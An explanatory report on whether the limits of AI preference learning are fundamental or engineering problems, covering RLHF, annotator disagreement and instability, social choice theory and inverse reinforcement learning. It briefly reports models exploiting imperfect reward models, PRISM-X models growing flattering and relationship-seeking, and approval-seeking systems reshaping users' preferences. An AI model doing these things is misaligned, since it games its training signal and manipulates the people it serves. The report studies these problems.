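# Are the limits of AI systems in modelling human preferences fundamental or an engineering problem?

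## Preference learning, and what would make its limits fundamental

Preference learning means using people's choices, ratings or other behaviour to fit a model of what they want. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, use it to turn a program that continues text into an assistant whose answers people find useful and acceptable. In the first stage of training, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of documents. This makes it fluent, but a likely continuation can still be a bad answer. Developers cannot solve this by writing down everything a good answer requires, because too much of it is tacit. People are much better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at defining it, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out, and preference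 learning relies on this.

Preference learning is difficult because people disagree with one another, contradict themselves and often act against their own interests. Whether these facts make it impossible in principle or only laborious depends on how the method uses people's answers and on the meaning of "in principle".

### One prompt and two responses

The standard method of preference learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) traces it to revealed preference theory, the idea in economics that one can learn people's goals from what they do. Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised the present form in 2017.

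Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to lend money to a brother who has not repaid the last loan. The model produces response A, which advises lending only what the user could afford to lose, and response B, which advises refusing. The developer shows both to 100 annotators, people whose judgements of AI outputs serve as training data. Each annotator picks one response, and 73 pick A.

The developer then fits a reward model, a function that gives each response a score. To connect scores with choices, most developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

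P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores and e is about 2.718. If the scores are equal, the chance that A is preferred is one half. If A leads by 1, the chance is 73 per cent, and if A leads by 3, it is 95 per cent. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the chance, because only the difference between them matters.

Fitting works by trial and correction. For each comparison the training program takes the probability that the formula gave to the annotator's actual choice, and records the negative logarithm of that probability as a loss. Then it adjusts the scores to bring the average loss down. With 73 choices for A and 27 for B, the average loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal, 0.58 if A leads by 1 and 0.67 if A leads by 2, so the fit settles very near 1. (Real developers seldom ask a hundred people about one pair. Their reward model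 is a neural network that learns from many prompts at once and has to score responses no annotator has ever seen.)

But a lead of 1 fits two different populations. In one, everyone prefers A but picks B about a quarter of the time out of haste or a passing mood. In the other, 73 people would pick A every time and 27 would pick B every time. The second case is heterogeneity, a real difference between people. RLHF in its usual form assumes the first. Halpern and colleagues describe it as treating annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth.

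The last step trains the policy, which for a language model is the set of probabilities it gives to possible responses. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of responses with high scores. Without a restraint, language models often learn to produce nonsensical text at this stage, Casper and colleagues report, because the reward model is only an imperfect stand-in for human judgement and hard optimisation finds its errors. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and maximise

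average reward − (1/β) × KL(new policy, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another, and β sets how hard training pushes towards high scores. In the ideal case the solution is simple: the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(β × score). Take A and B as the only possible responses, and let the starting model give them equal chances. With β at 1, the trained model answers A 73 per cent of the time, which happens to match the annotators. With β at 5 it answers A more than 99 per cent of the time. The view of 27 people in 100 has then all but disappeared from the model's answers, and nobody need have decided that it should.

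### Comparisons and written rules in 2026

Human comparisons are now one of several kinds of training data. Google's EU summary of training data for the Gemini 3 Pro family (2026) lists human-preference data beside instruction-tuning and reinforcement-learning data. Google also sells preference tuning to cloud customers, who can tune a model with their own examples, each consisting of a prompt, a preferred response and a dispreferred one (Google Cloud, *About preference tuning for Gemini models*).

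In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes post-training (everything after pretraining) as aimed at the values in a written constitution. Crowd workers still contribute by selecting preferred responses, evaluating safety and trying to provoke bad behaviour. The idea of a constitution comes from Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which a second language model compares two responses using written principles, and its judgments replace human ones in training the reward model. This moves the disagreement to an earlier stage without settling it. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues observe in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that somebody has to choose the principles, and the inventors of Constitutional AI admitted that they chose theirs "in a fairly ad-hoc way".

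OpenAI uses its own rulebook, the Model Spec, to train and evaluate models. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which no user or developer can override, from defaults, which they can. A "chain of command" ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users in case they conflict. The company also considers whether a sufficiently capable model could work out the right behaviour without these rules, from a short goal such as "be helpful and safe". It accepts that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, but it says of values, "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make". If that is right, some of the difficulty will remain however much the models improve.

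### "Tractable" and "fundamental"

Casper and colleagues made the best-known attempt to sort the difficulties, listing 23 problems with RLHF and labelling 13 of them tractable and 10 fundamental. They call a problem tractable if developers could reasonably address it within RLHF by improving their methods, and fundamental if overcoming it would require a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. Two of the fundamental problems concern the reward function itself. An individual's values are hard to represent with a reward function because what people prefer depends on context, changes over time and may not reduce to a reward at all. A single reward function also cannot represent a diverse society, because it treats differences between annotators as noise, so the majority's preferences prevail.

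*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* acknowledges that its line between tractable and fundamental problems is soft, and its examples show this. It classes annotators' careless mistakes as tractable, although no one can eliminate them. It classes the trade-off between the cost and quality of feedback as fundamental because it is unavoidable in practice, but that is a point about budgets. The difficulty of representing one person's values with a reward function is called "marginal", since better modelling would help. The difficulty of representing a diverse society with a single reward function is called a limitation of AI alignment in general, not of RLHF in particular, which is a much larger claim than the label "fundamental" supports. A developer can avoid this problem as stated by fitting several reward functions, or one for each user,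 and the paper itself mentions methods that model several evaluators or tune a model to an individual. A classification of one method's problems cannot settle whether any difficulty remains after that.

In this report, a limit is fundamental if better data, models and computation cannot remove it while the goal stays the same. If they can remove it or make it small, it is an engineering limit. Whether a limit is fundamental therefore depends on the goal and on the kind of evidence available. For example, a limit that is fundamental for someone who has only comparisons may disappear if they can also ask questions.

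### Five things "impossible" can mean

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI safety, as saying that people use the word "impossible" in two ways. They may mean that there is a mathematical proof from stated axioms, or they may mean "I can't see any way to do that". Yudkowsky admitted that he had always used the word in the second sense. Claims about preference learning need a finer division.

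1. One method fails. A couple have a house with a single thermostat; she wants her study at 18 degrees and he wants his at 23. No setting will do, but a second thermostat will. The objection to a single reward function is of this type, at least until someone shows that several functions fail too.

2. One kind of data is too poor. An election official who counts a million ballots, each with one cross on it, still cannot tell whether the winner's supporters adore her or barely put up with her. More ballots of the same design would not help, whereas a ballot with room for ratings might. Casper and colleagues cite a proof of this type from 2016: without further context, yes-or-no preferences cannot reveal which mixture of reward functions produced them. Such a limit is fundamental relative to the data and disappears, wholly or in part, when the data change.

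3. No behavioural evidence is enough. A father loses to his daughter at chess every Sunday. He may be a poor player, or he may be a good one who wants her to win. The next hundred games will fit both accounts, and so will his protests that he is trying his best. An observer can decide between them only by bringing in an assumption about fathers, or about chess, that the games did not supply. Here the way out is a premise, and more observation is no substitute for it.

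4. The requirements contradict each other. Suppose the couple with the thermostat share a bedroom, and each insists on the temperature that suits them. A perfect record of both people's wishes is no use, since they know the wishes already. They can take turns, meet at twenty and a half degrees or sleep apart, but in each case one of them at least has given up part of what they asked for. Results of this type are fundamental for the goal as stated. They leave open whether a slightly weaker goal would serve nearly as well.

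5. The cost is too high. An army could have a tailor measure every recruit, and instead it issues uniforms in a dozen sizes. Nothing forbids the tailor, and if tailoring became cheap enough the army might hire him. The trade-off between cost and quality that Casper and colleagues call fundamental belongs here, and so does their trade-off between rich feedback and efficient feedback. Limits of cost are engineering limits even when they are severe, though a proof that the cost must grow very steeply can make the difference academic.

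These meanings are easy to confuse because a single complaint can shift between them. For example, "People disagree, so RLHF cannot represent them" may be a point about using one reward function, about what comparisons leave out, or about demands that no system could meet. Each problem needs a different response, and for the last, the only option is compromise.

### The two positions

Arguments that alignment with human values is impossible usually start from conflict between those values. Vinding (2018), in *Is AI Alignment Possible?*, argues that no one can solve the problem with any precision, "not merely in practice but in principle", for two reasons. The first is a contradiction between requirements, in the sense used above. People's values are flatly opposed on very important questions. Some moral philosophers think the ideal future population is zero, for example, while many classical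 utilitarians want it to be very large. Any single goal for a machine would therefore conflict strongly with the values of a large part of humanity.

Vinding's second reason would apply even if there were only one person to please. He says a brain holds far too little information to contain an answer to every future dilemma. He compares the task to predicting, from someone's present brain state, which dishes they will like in twenty years, when the ingredients have yet to be invented. A little new information can reverse a considered view, as when a modest number of arguments turned Vinding himself from a classical into a negative utilitarian (roughly, someone who gives priority to reducing suffering). His argument goes further than the chess example, in which the father has a definite wish that can't be inferred from his moves, because it implies that the wish often doesn't exist yet.

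Yampolskiy quotes both arguments in his case that humans cannot fully control advanced AI. He sets a severe standard, complete certainty of safety and control, and on values in particular he relies heavily on other writers' assessments rather than offering a proof. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies two theorems from social choice theory, the mathematical study of rules for combining many people's preferences, to the annotators of RLHF. Kenneth Arrow's theorem shows that no voting rule can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions, and Amartya Sen's concerns the clash between individual rights and unanimous wishes. Mishra concludes that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible" if the process is to be democratic. He nevertheless makes modest, practical recommendations, asking developers to disclose the voting rule they use and to build models narrowly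 aligned with particular groups of users.

The opposing camp treats the same theory as practical guidance. Conitzer and colleagues accept that careless aggregation can yield cyclical or inconsistent collective choices, but argue that social choice theorists have studied such failures for decades and developed ways to prevent them. They see the open questions as matters of design: who gives feedback, in what form, and by what rule developers combine it. Halpern and colleagues likewise describe a "broad toolbox" of aggregation methods with known properties.

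They acknowledge that these methods leave problems unsolved. An election has a fixed list of candidates, but a language model can produce an effectively unlimited number of responses, and annotators see only a few. The system has to generalise to new responses, new prompts and people whom no one consulted. A fair reward model is also not enough, because users interact with the policy trained on it, and that training can distort what the reward model got right. Someone must also choose a voting method. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which three established methods produce three different rankings from the same 23 ballots, with no basis in the ballots for preferring one.

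The two camps are closer than their titles suggest. Vinding ends by allowing that people can still build in rules that compromise between strongly opposed values, and Conitzer and colleagues ask for roughly that, with the terms of the compromise declared. They differ largely over what counts as success. Conflicting values are enough, without a theorem, to rule out a machine that does exactly what everyone would want, but they are the problem to be solved if alignment means a defensible way of deciding among people who want different things. Vinding's second argument is harder to accommodate, because voting rules need a definite input from each person, and Mishra likewise assumes that every annotator has a complete and consistent ranking of the options. If people do not have such rankings, the proofs and the remedies both rest on a false assumption.

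## Whether people hold stable preferences, and how much they disagree

Voting rules and reward models make assumptions about annotators' preferences, and a set of labels is seldom enough to tell whether those assumptions are true. The 73 to 27 split over the loan could arise because people waver, because they want different things, or for a third reason.

The annotators may have interpreted "better" differently, with some judging which answer was kinder to the brother and others which was safer for the user's savings. In this case, they would all have agreed if the developer had asked about either point alone, so their disagreement, like wavering, is not heterogeneity.

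A developer with unstable annotators can ask more often and average the answers. If the annotators read the question differently, the developer can rewrite it. Neither measure removes disagreement between people whose preferences differ, so the developer needs to know how much of the disagreement is of that kind. The developer can find this out by asking a further question, but not from one round of labels, because all three populations produce the same split of 73 to 27.

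| Why 27 people chose B | Same question a week later | A more exact question |
|---|---|---|
| They would answer differently another day | Each person repeats their choice about 61% of the time | The split remains |
| They read the question differently | Everyone repeats their choice | The split disappears |
| They want different things | Everyone repeats their choice | The split remains |

(The 61 per cent is the chance that two independent answers from one person match, 0.73² + 0.27².)

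Few datasets allow either test. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that in the widely used ones, the same person rarely judges the same output twice. Yet many judgements by one person can reveal a pattern that is hard to see in a single judgement. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied four annotators who decided whether one sentence followed from another and explained each decision. From one label and its explanation, a classifier identified the annotator 57 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by guessing. From averages of 50, it was right 96 per cent of the time. The classifier was helped by differences in writing style, so these figures overstate how much the annotators' judgements differed, but the four did use the labels in different proportions.

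There is also good evidence that some disagreement comes from the wording of the task. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), Nakamura, Tan and Yean each classified 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, working separately from the same written instructions. The texts they disagreed on also tended to divide crowd workers and language models, which suggests that the disagreement came from the texts or the instructions. When they clarified vague instructions, agreement among the human coders rose. Small changes of wording can also lower agreement. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites an experiment in which agreement between annotators fell from 0.81 to 0.72 after the guidelines were paraphrased, even though the annotators had confirmed that both versions described the same task. These figures are on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement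 expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Preference data are probably worse in this respect, since "helpful" is more open to interpretation than most coding instructions. One annotator may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Ghafouri and colleagues note that consistency checks can't detect these differences. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give the same answers every time.

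### The same person, asked twice

Political scientists encountered unstable survey answers long before AI developers did. Philip Converse (1964) analysed interviews with the same American voters in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, a voter's answer in one interview only weakly predicted their answer in the next. It predicted the answer four years later about as well as the answer two years later, whereas one would expect a weaker link over four years if opinions had been drifting. Converse concluded that a minority held firm views and that the rest answered more or less at random. Answers with no opinion behind them are called non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and offering "don't know" as an option can change a survey's results dramatically.

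A constructed preference is different because the person does weigh real considerations, but forms the judgement on the spot. Paul Slovic (1995) made the case for this in *The Construction of Preference*. In one of his experiments, people adjusted one of two gift packages, each containing cash and a book of coupons, until both were worth the same to them. Later they had to choose between the two. If the packages were equal in value, the choices should have split about evenly, but most people chose the package that was better on the component they thought more important. They had weighed cash against coupons differently when matching the packages than when choosing between them.

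Preference reversals show the same effect with money at stake. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered people pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a small win and the other with a low chance of a large one. Many chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one when asked to price each. This matters for RLHF because some datasets record direct choices while others infer them from separate ratings.

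Changing the wording alone can change what people choose. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981) asked participants to choose between two programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. In one group, participants read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain and the second had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, and 72 per cent chose the first. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, which is the same outcome, and only 22 per cent chose it.

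Recent retests have used questions closer to those that AI developers ask. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. It enlarged a design from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), which had run two experiments with 30 and 82 participants. Each session contained 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions departed from their own usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when one patient was better on seven of the eight features, and less consistent when the features pulled in different directions. These were careful participants, since the study began with 1,410 people and kept only those who passed every attention check and came back.

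Interviews about the same kind of choice suggest that people sometimes construct their preferences while being asked about them. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), two participants changed their minds about whether a patient's dependants mattered when the interviewer asked for their reasons.

The evidence is thinner for chatbot answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people to compare answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68 per cent of the time. The rate was 74 per cent where they had first called one response much better, and 59 per cent where they had called it slightly better. With only 75 comparisons, the overall figure has a margin of error of at least ten points either way. The scoring was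 also strict, since a second judgement of "about the same" did not count as a match.

People judge some things consistently. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), eight annotators rated how similar two responses were, and their ratings stayed highly stable when they saw the pairs again later in reverse order. But they were describing the responses, which is easier than saying which one they preferred.

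### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should find out whether annotators' answers are preferences before debating how to combine them. They looked for unstable answers in PRISM, a dataset of conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models, introduced in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Each participant wrote an opening message, rated up to four replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100, and then continued the conversation with the model whose reply they rated highest.

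Their scheme sorts annotators' answers into four categories. Non-attitudes carry no information about values, and developers should discard them or give them little weight. One PRISM annotator saw the message "Hello" and the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, and rated the reply 10, 50 and 100. Constructed preferences carry some information, though it may not hold in another context. One annotator rated the same noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Measurement artifacts come from a faulty task or a lapse of attention, as when a reply that merely repeated the user's message was rated 1 and later 47. Developers should fix the task or screen the annotators. Genuine preferences are the ones to train on because they hold up over time and under rewording,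 although some are still half-formed.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for conflicts in 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges, each pair rated by the same PRISM participant. In 136 pairs, or one in five, the two scores differed by at least 15 points. (They also report that the median annotator gave conflicting scores on 56 per cent of similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with one in five overall.) In 44 of the 136 pairs, the prompt, response and model were identical, yet the scores differed by 35 points on average. The researchers classified 25 of these 44 pairs as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

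The 57 per cent figure comes from 44 cases selected because their scores conflicted, so it doesn't show how common non-attitudes are among all preference ratings. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgement of the content. They counted every conflict over a greeting as a non-attitude because they could think of no preference anyone might have about greetings. Some of the scores may have conflicted because PRISM participants rated replies side by side. A plain greeting may get 100 next to three bad replies and 50 next to three better ones.

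The second test used *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people in the United States rated the harmfulness of the same 150 requests from 0 to 100. Nobody rated a request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of requests that they judged equivalent in meaning. An annotator's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points in 17 per cent of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded version. But the annotators as a group also rated the first version 15 points higher, so ordinary readers may not have considered the two equivalent.

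According to the paper's headline result, removing the most inconsistent annotators flips the majority safety verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts and shifts mean ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. The detailed results show smaller effects. The researchers split the annotators into a more and a less consistent half, repeatedly drew groups of five, and took each group's majority verdict. Compared with groups drawn from all annotators, groups from the more consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11 per cent). Groups from the less consistent half reversed it on another 11 prompts, and the 18.6 per cent appears to be the two figures added together. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves' average ratings, so dropping one half would move the overall mean by only about half as much.

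The measure of inconsistency can also penalise reasonable distinctions between requests. It compares the spread of a person's ratings within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, with the spread of a random selection of that person's ratings. An annotator who gives every request about self-harm 90 points counts as consistent, while one who distinguishes a worried parent's question from a request for instructions counts as less consistent, even though PluriHarms deliberately includes both mild and severe requests. The less consistent annotators were more lenient on average, and some of them may have distinguished more carefully between requests. The result still shows that in groups of five, a common size in practice, the choice of annotators can determine about one in ten safety labels. There is also no easy way to screen annotators for consistency, since age, education, politics and psychological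 traits predicted almost none of it.

### Weak preferences are still preferences

Someone who picks A 75 per cent of the time still gives the developer information about their preference. The Bradley–Terry model represents this as a score for A about 1.1 higher than the alternative's, and it is sensible to train on that difference. The preference is also not hard to detect. If the developer asks the person nine times, A will win a majority of the answers 95 per cent of the time.

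Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reply for constructed preferences, where the variation comes from reasons the person weighs. They reject it in two other cases. If the person has no preference, a 75 per cent tendency may be due to chance in a few answers. If the variation follows the wording or the order of the responses, averaging makes the problem worse, because nine answers to the same biased question measure the bias more precisely.

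Both objections are sound, but developers can still measure preferences. They can reverse the order of the responses, vary the wording and offer "no preference" as an answer. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5 to 8 per cent of items would add 5 to 10 per cent to the cost of annotation and would be enough to find the least reliable annotators. Little is lost when a person has no preference at all. Someone who doesn't care which of two greetings a chatbot uses can't be disappointed by either, but training does harm when it treats that indifference as a preference.

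### How far people differ from one another

In early RLHF work, from 2020 to 2022, people who judged the same pair of responses agreed 63 to 77 per cent of the time, according to figures that Casper and colleagues collected. Chance agreement would be 50 per cent. These rates are compatible with people's values differing a good deal or not at all, because each person's choices can also be inconsistent. For example, if two people favour the same response but each independently picks it only 80 per cent of the time, they will agree 68 per cent of the time.

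*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined disagreements between annotators in two datasets built mainly from real users' requests. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs of responses with four annotators for each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five. Leaving out cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference, annotators disagreed about the better response on 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2. On 11 per cent of all pairs in MultiPref and 15 per cent in HelpSteer2, some annotators strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other. The usual public version of HelpSteer2 had left out the samples with high disagreement, so a developer who trained on it would have seen less disagreement than there was among the annotators.

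The researchers then classified samples of these disagreements by cause, allowing more than one cause for each. Length contributed to 38 per cent of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44 per cent in HelpSteer2, format to 20 and 32 per cent, unclear requests to 20 and 22 per cent, and factual or other errors in a response to 14 and 24 per cent. The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste and not from annotators' mistakes. This is convincing about mistakes, but when a request is unclear, people disagree because they read it differently, which is not a difference in taste. Without a retest, it is also impossible to know how many of those who wanted a short answer would want one a week later.

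Annotators can disagree only about the responses they are shown, which are often similar. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each. Two responses reflected opposite ends of a value dimension, such as secular versus traditional, one was balanced, and one was a language model's default answer. In all five countries, people's choices varied widely along both main dimensions. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, their answers were nearly always secular and in favour of self-expression. The region covered by the models' scores contained only 41 per cent of the human scores.

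Some of that human spread is noise. Each person's score on each dimension is an average over roughly seven prompts, and someone who chose at random among the three written responses would get a score with a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, so even a population with no views would look moderately diverse. The contrast with the models still matters for anyone collecting data, because when a model wrote four candidate responses in the usual way, in 60 to 80 per cent of cases none of them expressed traditional values, or none expressed values of economic and physical security. A grieving user who would have liked an answer that spoke of faith cannot show that preference if all four candidates are secular.

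This gap was easy to narrow. When the researchers told a single model to write four responses that represent diverse values, the share of sets with at least one traditional response rose from 15 to 60 per cent, and the share with at least one stressing security rose from 30 to 53 per cent. They used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people from the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can observe disagreement directly.

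PRISM contains 68,371 ratings, but it can't be used to measure how much people disagree about the same answer. Participants wrote their own prompts, so people from different countries were scoring answers to different questions. The dataset is better suited to studying what each person likes across many conversations. Two of its three kinds of conversation deliberately seek contentious topics, by inviting people to raise something that expresses their values or something controversial where they live. Its sample is broad but leans towards white, Western and English-speaking people.

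PluriHarms has the opposite design, with few requests and a hundred judges for each. Almost two thirds of its requests come from the middle of the range between harmless and clearly dangerous, so it contains far more disagreement than ordinary chatbot traffic would. The judges agreed most about requests at the harmless end and disagreed more about those in the middle and upper-middle range, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often mentions in cases of self-harm. They gave higher harm ratings to requests that touched on harm to children, self-harm or crime, while psychological and social harms had less effect on the ratings.

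Annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3 per cent of the variation in the PluriHarms ratings, and 6.9 per cent once Li and colleagues included interactions between traits. The content of the request explained 27 per cent. Because traits explained so little, a developer can learn only a limited amount by sorting people into groups, but individuals could still have views of their own.

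In these studies, people largely agree on which answer is better when the difference is clear, and that a question about the university degrees of bank executives is harmless. They disagree about length and layout, when a chatbot should refuse and how it should phrase the refusal, borderline requests, and religion and tradition when the responses differ on them. Many of these disagreements matter little to society and are easy to accommodate, since one user can have short answers and another long ones. Disagreement about refusals is harder to accommodate because a rule about them usually applies to everybody.

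### How instability caps accuracy

If people don't repeat their own answers, no model can predict those answers perfectly. Take the 68 per cent repeat rate from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, and suppose that the person leans equally strongly on every item. Let p be the chance of picking the favoured response. Two answers match if both are the favoured response or both are the other one, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.68

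and p is 0.8. The best possible predictor names the favoured response every time and is right 80 per cent of the time. More data won't help it, and neither will a larger model.

The cap is lower if the person leans more strongly on some items than on others. Someone who is certain about 36 per cent of items and tosses a coin on the other 64 per cent also has a repeat rate of 68 per cent (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5), but even the best predictor would be right only 68 per cent of the time. If there are only two options and the answers are independent, all other patterns fall between this case and the one where the person leans equally strongly on every item. A repeat rate of 68 per cent therefore puts the cap between 68 and 80 per cent.

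A model's accuracy should be judged against how consistently people repeat their own preferences. The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicts 72.8 per cent of strong preferences. People repeated their strong preferences 73.9 per cent of the time, which puts the highest accuracy any model could reach between 74 and 85 per cent. The model may be close to that limit or twelve points short of it, and ten returning participants are too few to tell which. A similar limit applies to ratings. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) takes from classical test theory the rule that the correlation between observed and true scores equals the square root of the reliability, so ratings with a reliability of 0.64 limit any predictor to a correlation of 0.8.

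People's inconsistency does not explain every poor prediction. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought 530 PRISM participants back after two years and had the language model GPT-4o simulate each of them in the same experiment. GPT-4o's predictions of individual judgements were far less accurate than a baseline of how consistent people were with themselves.

In the loan example, a predictor with no information about who is answering does best by always predicting A, which caps its accuracy at 73 per cent. Given each annotator's identity and past answers, it can reach 100 per cent if the annotators want different things, but it stays at 73 if their answers are merely unstable. A gain in accuracy from adding this information is therefore evidence of real differences between people, whether in what they want or in how they read the question.

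The cap is a fundamental limit on predicting a person's next answer from the question and that person's past answers. A developer can still learn which response the person tends to favour by asking the question repeatedly, and for most purposes that tendency is what the developer needs.

### Preferences that change

A separate difficulty is that some people change their minds permanently. A person who wavers over which of two patients should get a kidney has one weak preference, which can be found by averaging their answers. But if someone decides after a week's reflection to stop counting a patient's past drinking, they have a new preference, and the average of their old and new answers may describe a view they never held.

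Keswani and colleagues found signs of both. They fitted a separate model to each participant's choices in each session, and the models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Over time, some participants took fewer features into account, and others just became harder to predict. For people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable, the error rate of trained models was 5 to 16 per cent higher than for stable participants, and it grew with time. The researchers would like AI systems to follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness, but a record of choices doesn't include the reasons for them. Asking people why they changed their minds would help, but it wouldn't settle whether the earlier or the later preference should count, which Keswani and colleagues leave open.

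The difficulty is greater if the AI system itself causes the change. Stated preferences are fairly easy to change. One experiment in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) trained annotators to judge by a particular formula, which then predicted their choices notably better than those of an untrained control group. The training was meant to make the answers fit the learning method's assumptions, but a chatbot that people talk to every day might have such an effect without anyone intending it. In the PRISM-X experiment, training on people's preferences made models more flattering and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user, because people reward such behaviour in short tests. Kirk and colleagues worry about the long-term consequences of this behaviour, which a session of under an hour can't measure.

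A system that learns to earn approval can do so by satisfying people's existing preferences or by changing those preferences to fit what it provides. People's ratings may be equally high in both cases, so a developer who objects to changing preferences this way needs a standard other than approval to rule it out.

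## Whether a person's values can be inferred from behaviour

A person's real values would be such a standard, if a developer could discover them. The obvious evidence is what people do when nobody is asking them to rate anything. In the most favourable case, there is only one person to please, her preferences are stable, and the developer knows exactly what she would do in every situation. There is then no disagreement, noise or shortage of data, and the only remaining problem is inferring what she wants from what she does.

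Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, is the standard technique for this step. Reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. IRL starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. It assumes that the person tries to maximise

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is today's reward, r₁ is tomorrow's, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Most versions allow for mistakes by treating people as noisily rational, which means that they choose better actions more often, much as the Bradley–Terry model has annotators choose better responses more often. Economists have estimated similar models since the 1980s, and Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two fields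 arrived independently at nearly the same mathematics.

The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Researchers used 110 million trips to fit a reward function with 360 million parameters for how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and it improved global route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes between using the technique to imitate someone and using it to find out what they want. The inferred reward must be the person's real one for the second use, but not for the first, provided that the imitation is good. Something close to imitation is enough for a route planner, but not for a system that acts on someone's behalf in unfamiliar situations.

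### Ambiguities that do little harm

Even a perfect planner's behaviour fits more than one reward function. Doubling every reward doesn't change the planner's choices. Neither does adding the same amount to each, as with a reward model's scores. This ambiguity is harmless because the new reward function ranks all courses of action as the old one did.

Observing a person in too few situations is a more practical problem. A commuter who always takes the motorway may like speed or dislike traffic lights. If the motorway is the only road without lights, an observer can't tell which, however many times she makes the trip, but might be able to tell from her journeys in other towns. If a person always acts optimally, observing her in a wide enough range of environments removes this ambiguity.

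A subtler ambiguity remains even if the person follows the assumed model exactly. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that expert behaviour determines the reward only up to a "state-dependent potential". Suppose that going to the gym adds 990 points to someone's reward today and subtracts 1,000 tomorrow, and that she values tomorrow's points at 99 per cent of today's. The two changes cancel out, so an observer can't tell from her behaviour whether her reward includes them. In general, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′ leaves her behaviour unchanged, where γ is her discount factor (0.99 in this example) and Φ is any function of the situation. This ambiguity too is harmless as long as the observer has her discount factor right.

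### A reward and a planner

The more serious argument begins when the person makes mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide the source of behaviour into two parts. The reward R represents everything the person wants. The planner p turns the reward into actions, and contains all her rationality, ignorance and bias. Together they produce her policy π:

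p(R) = π

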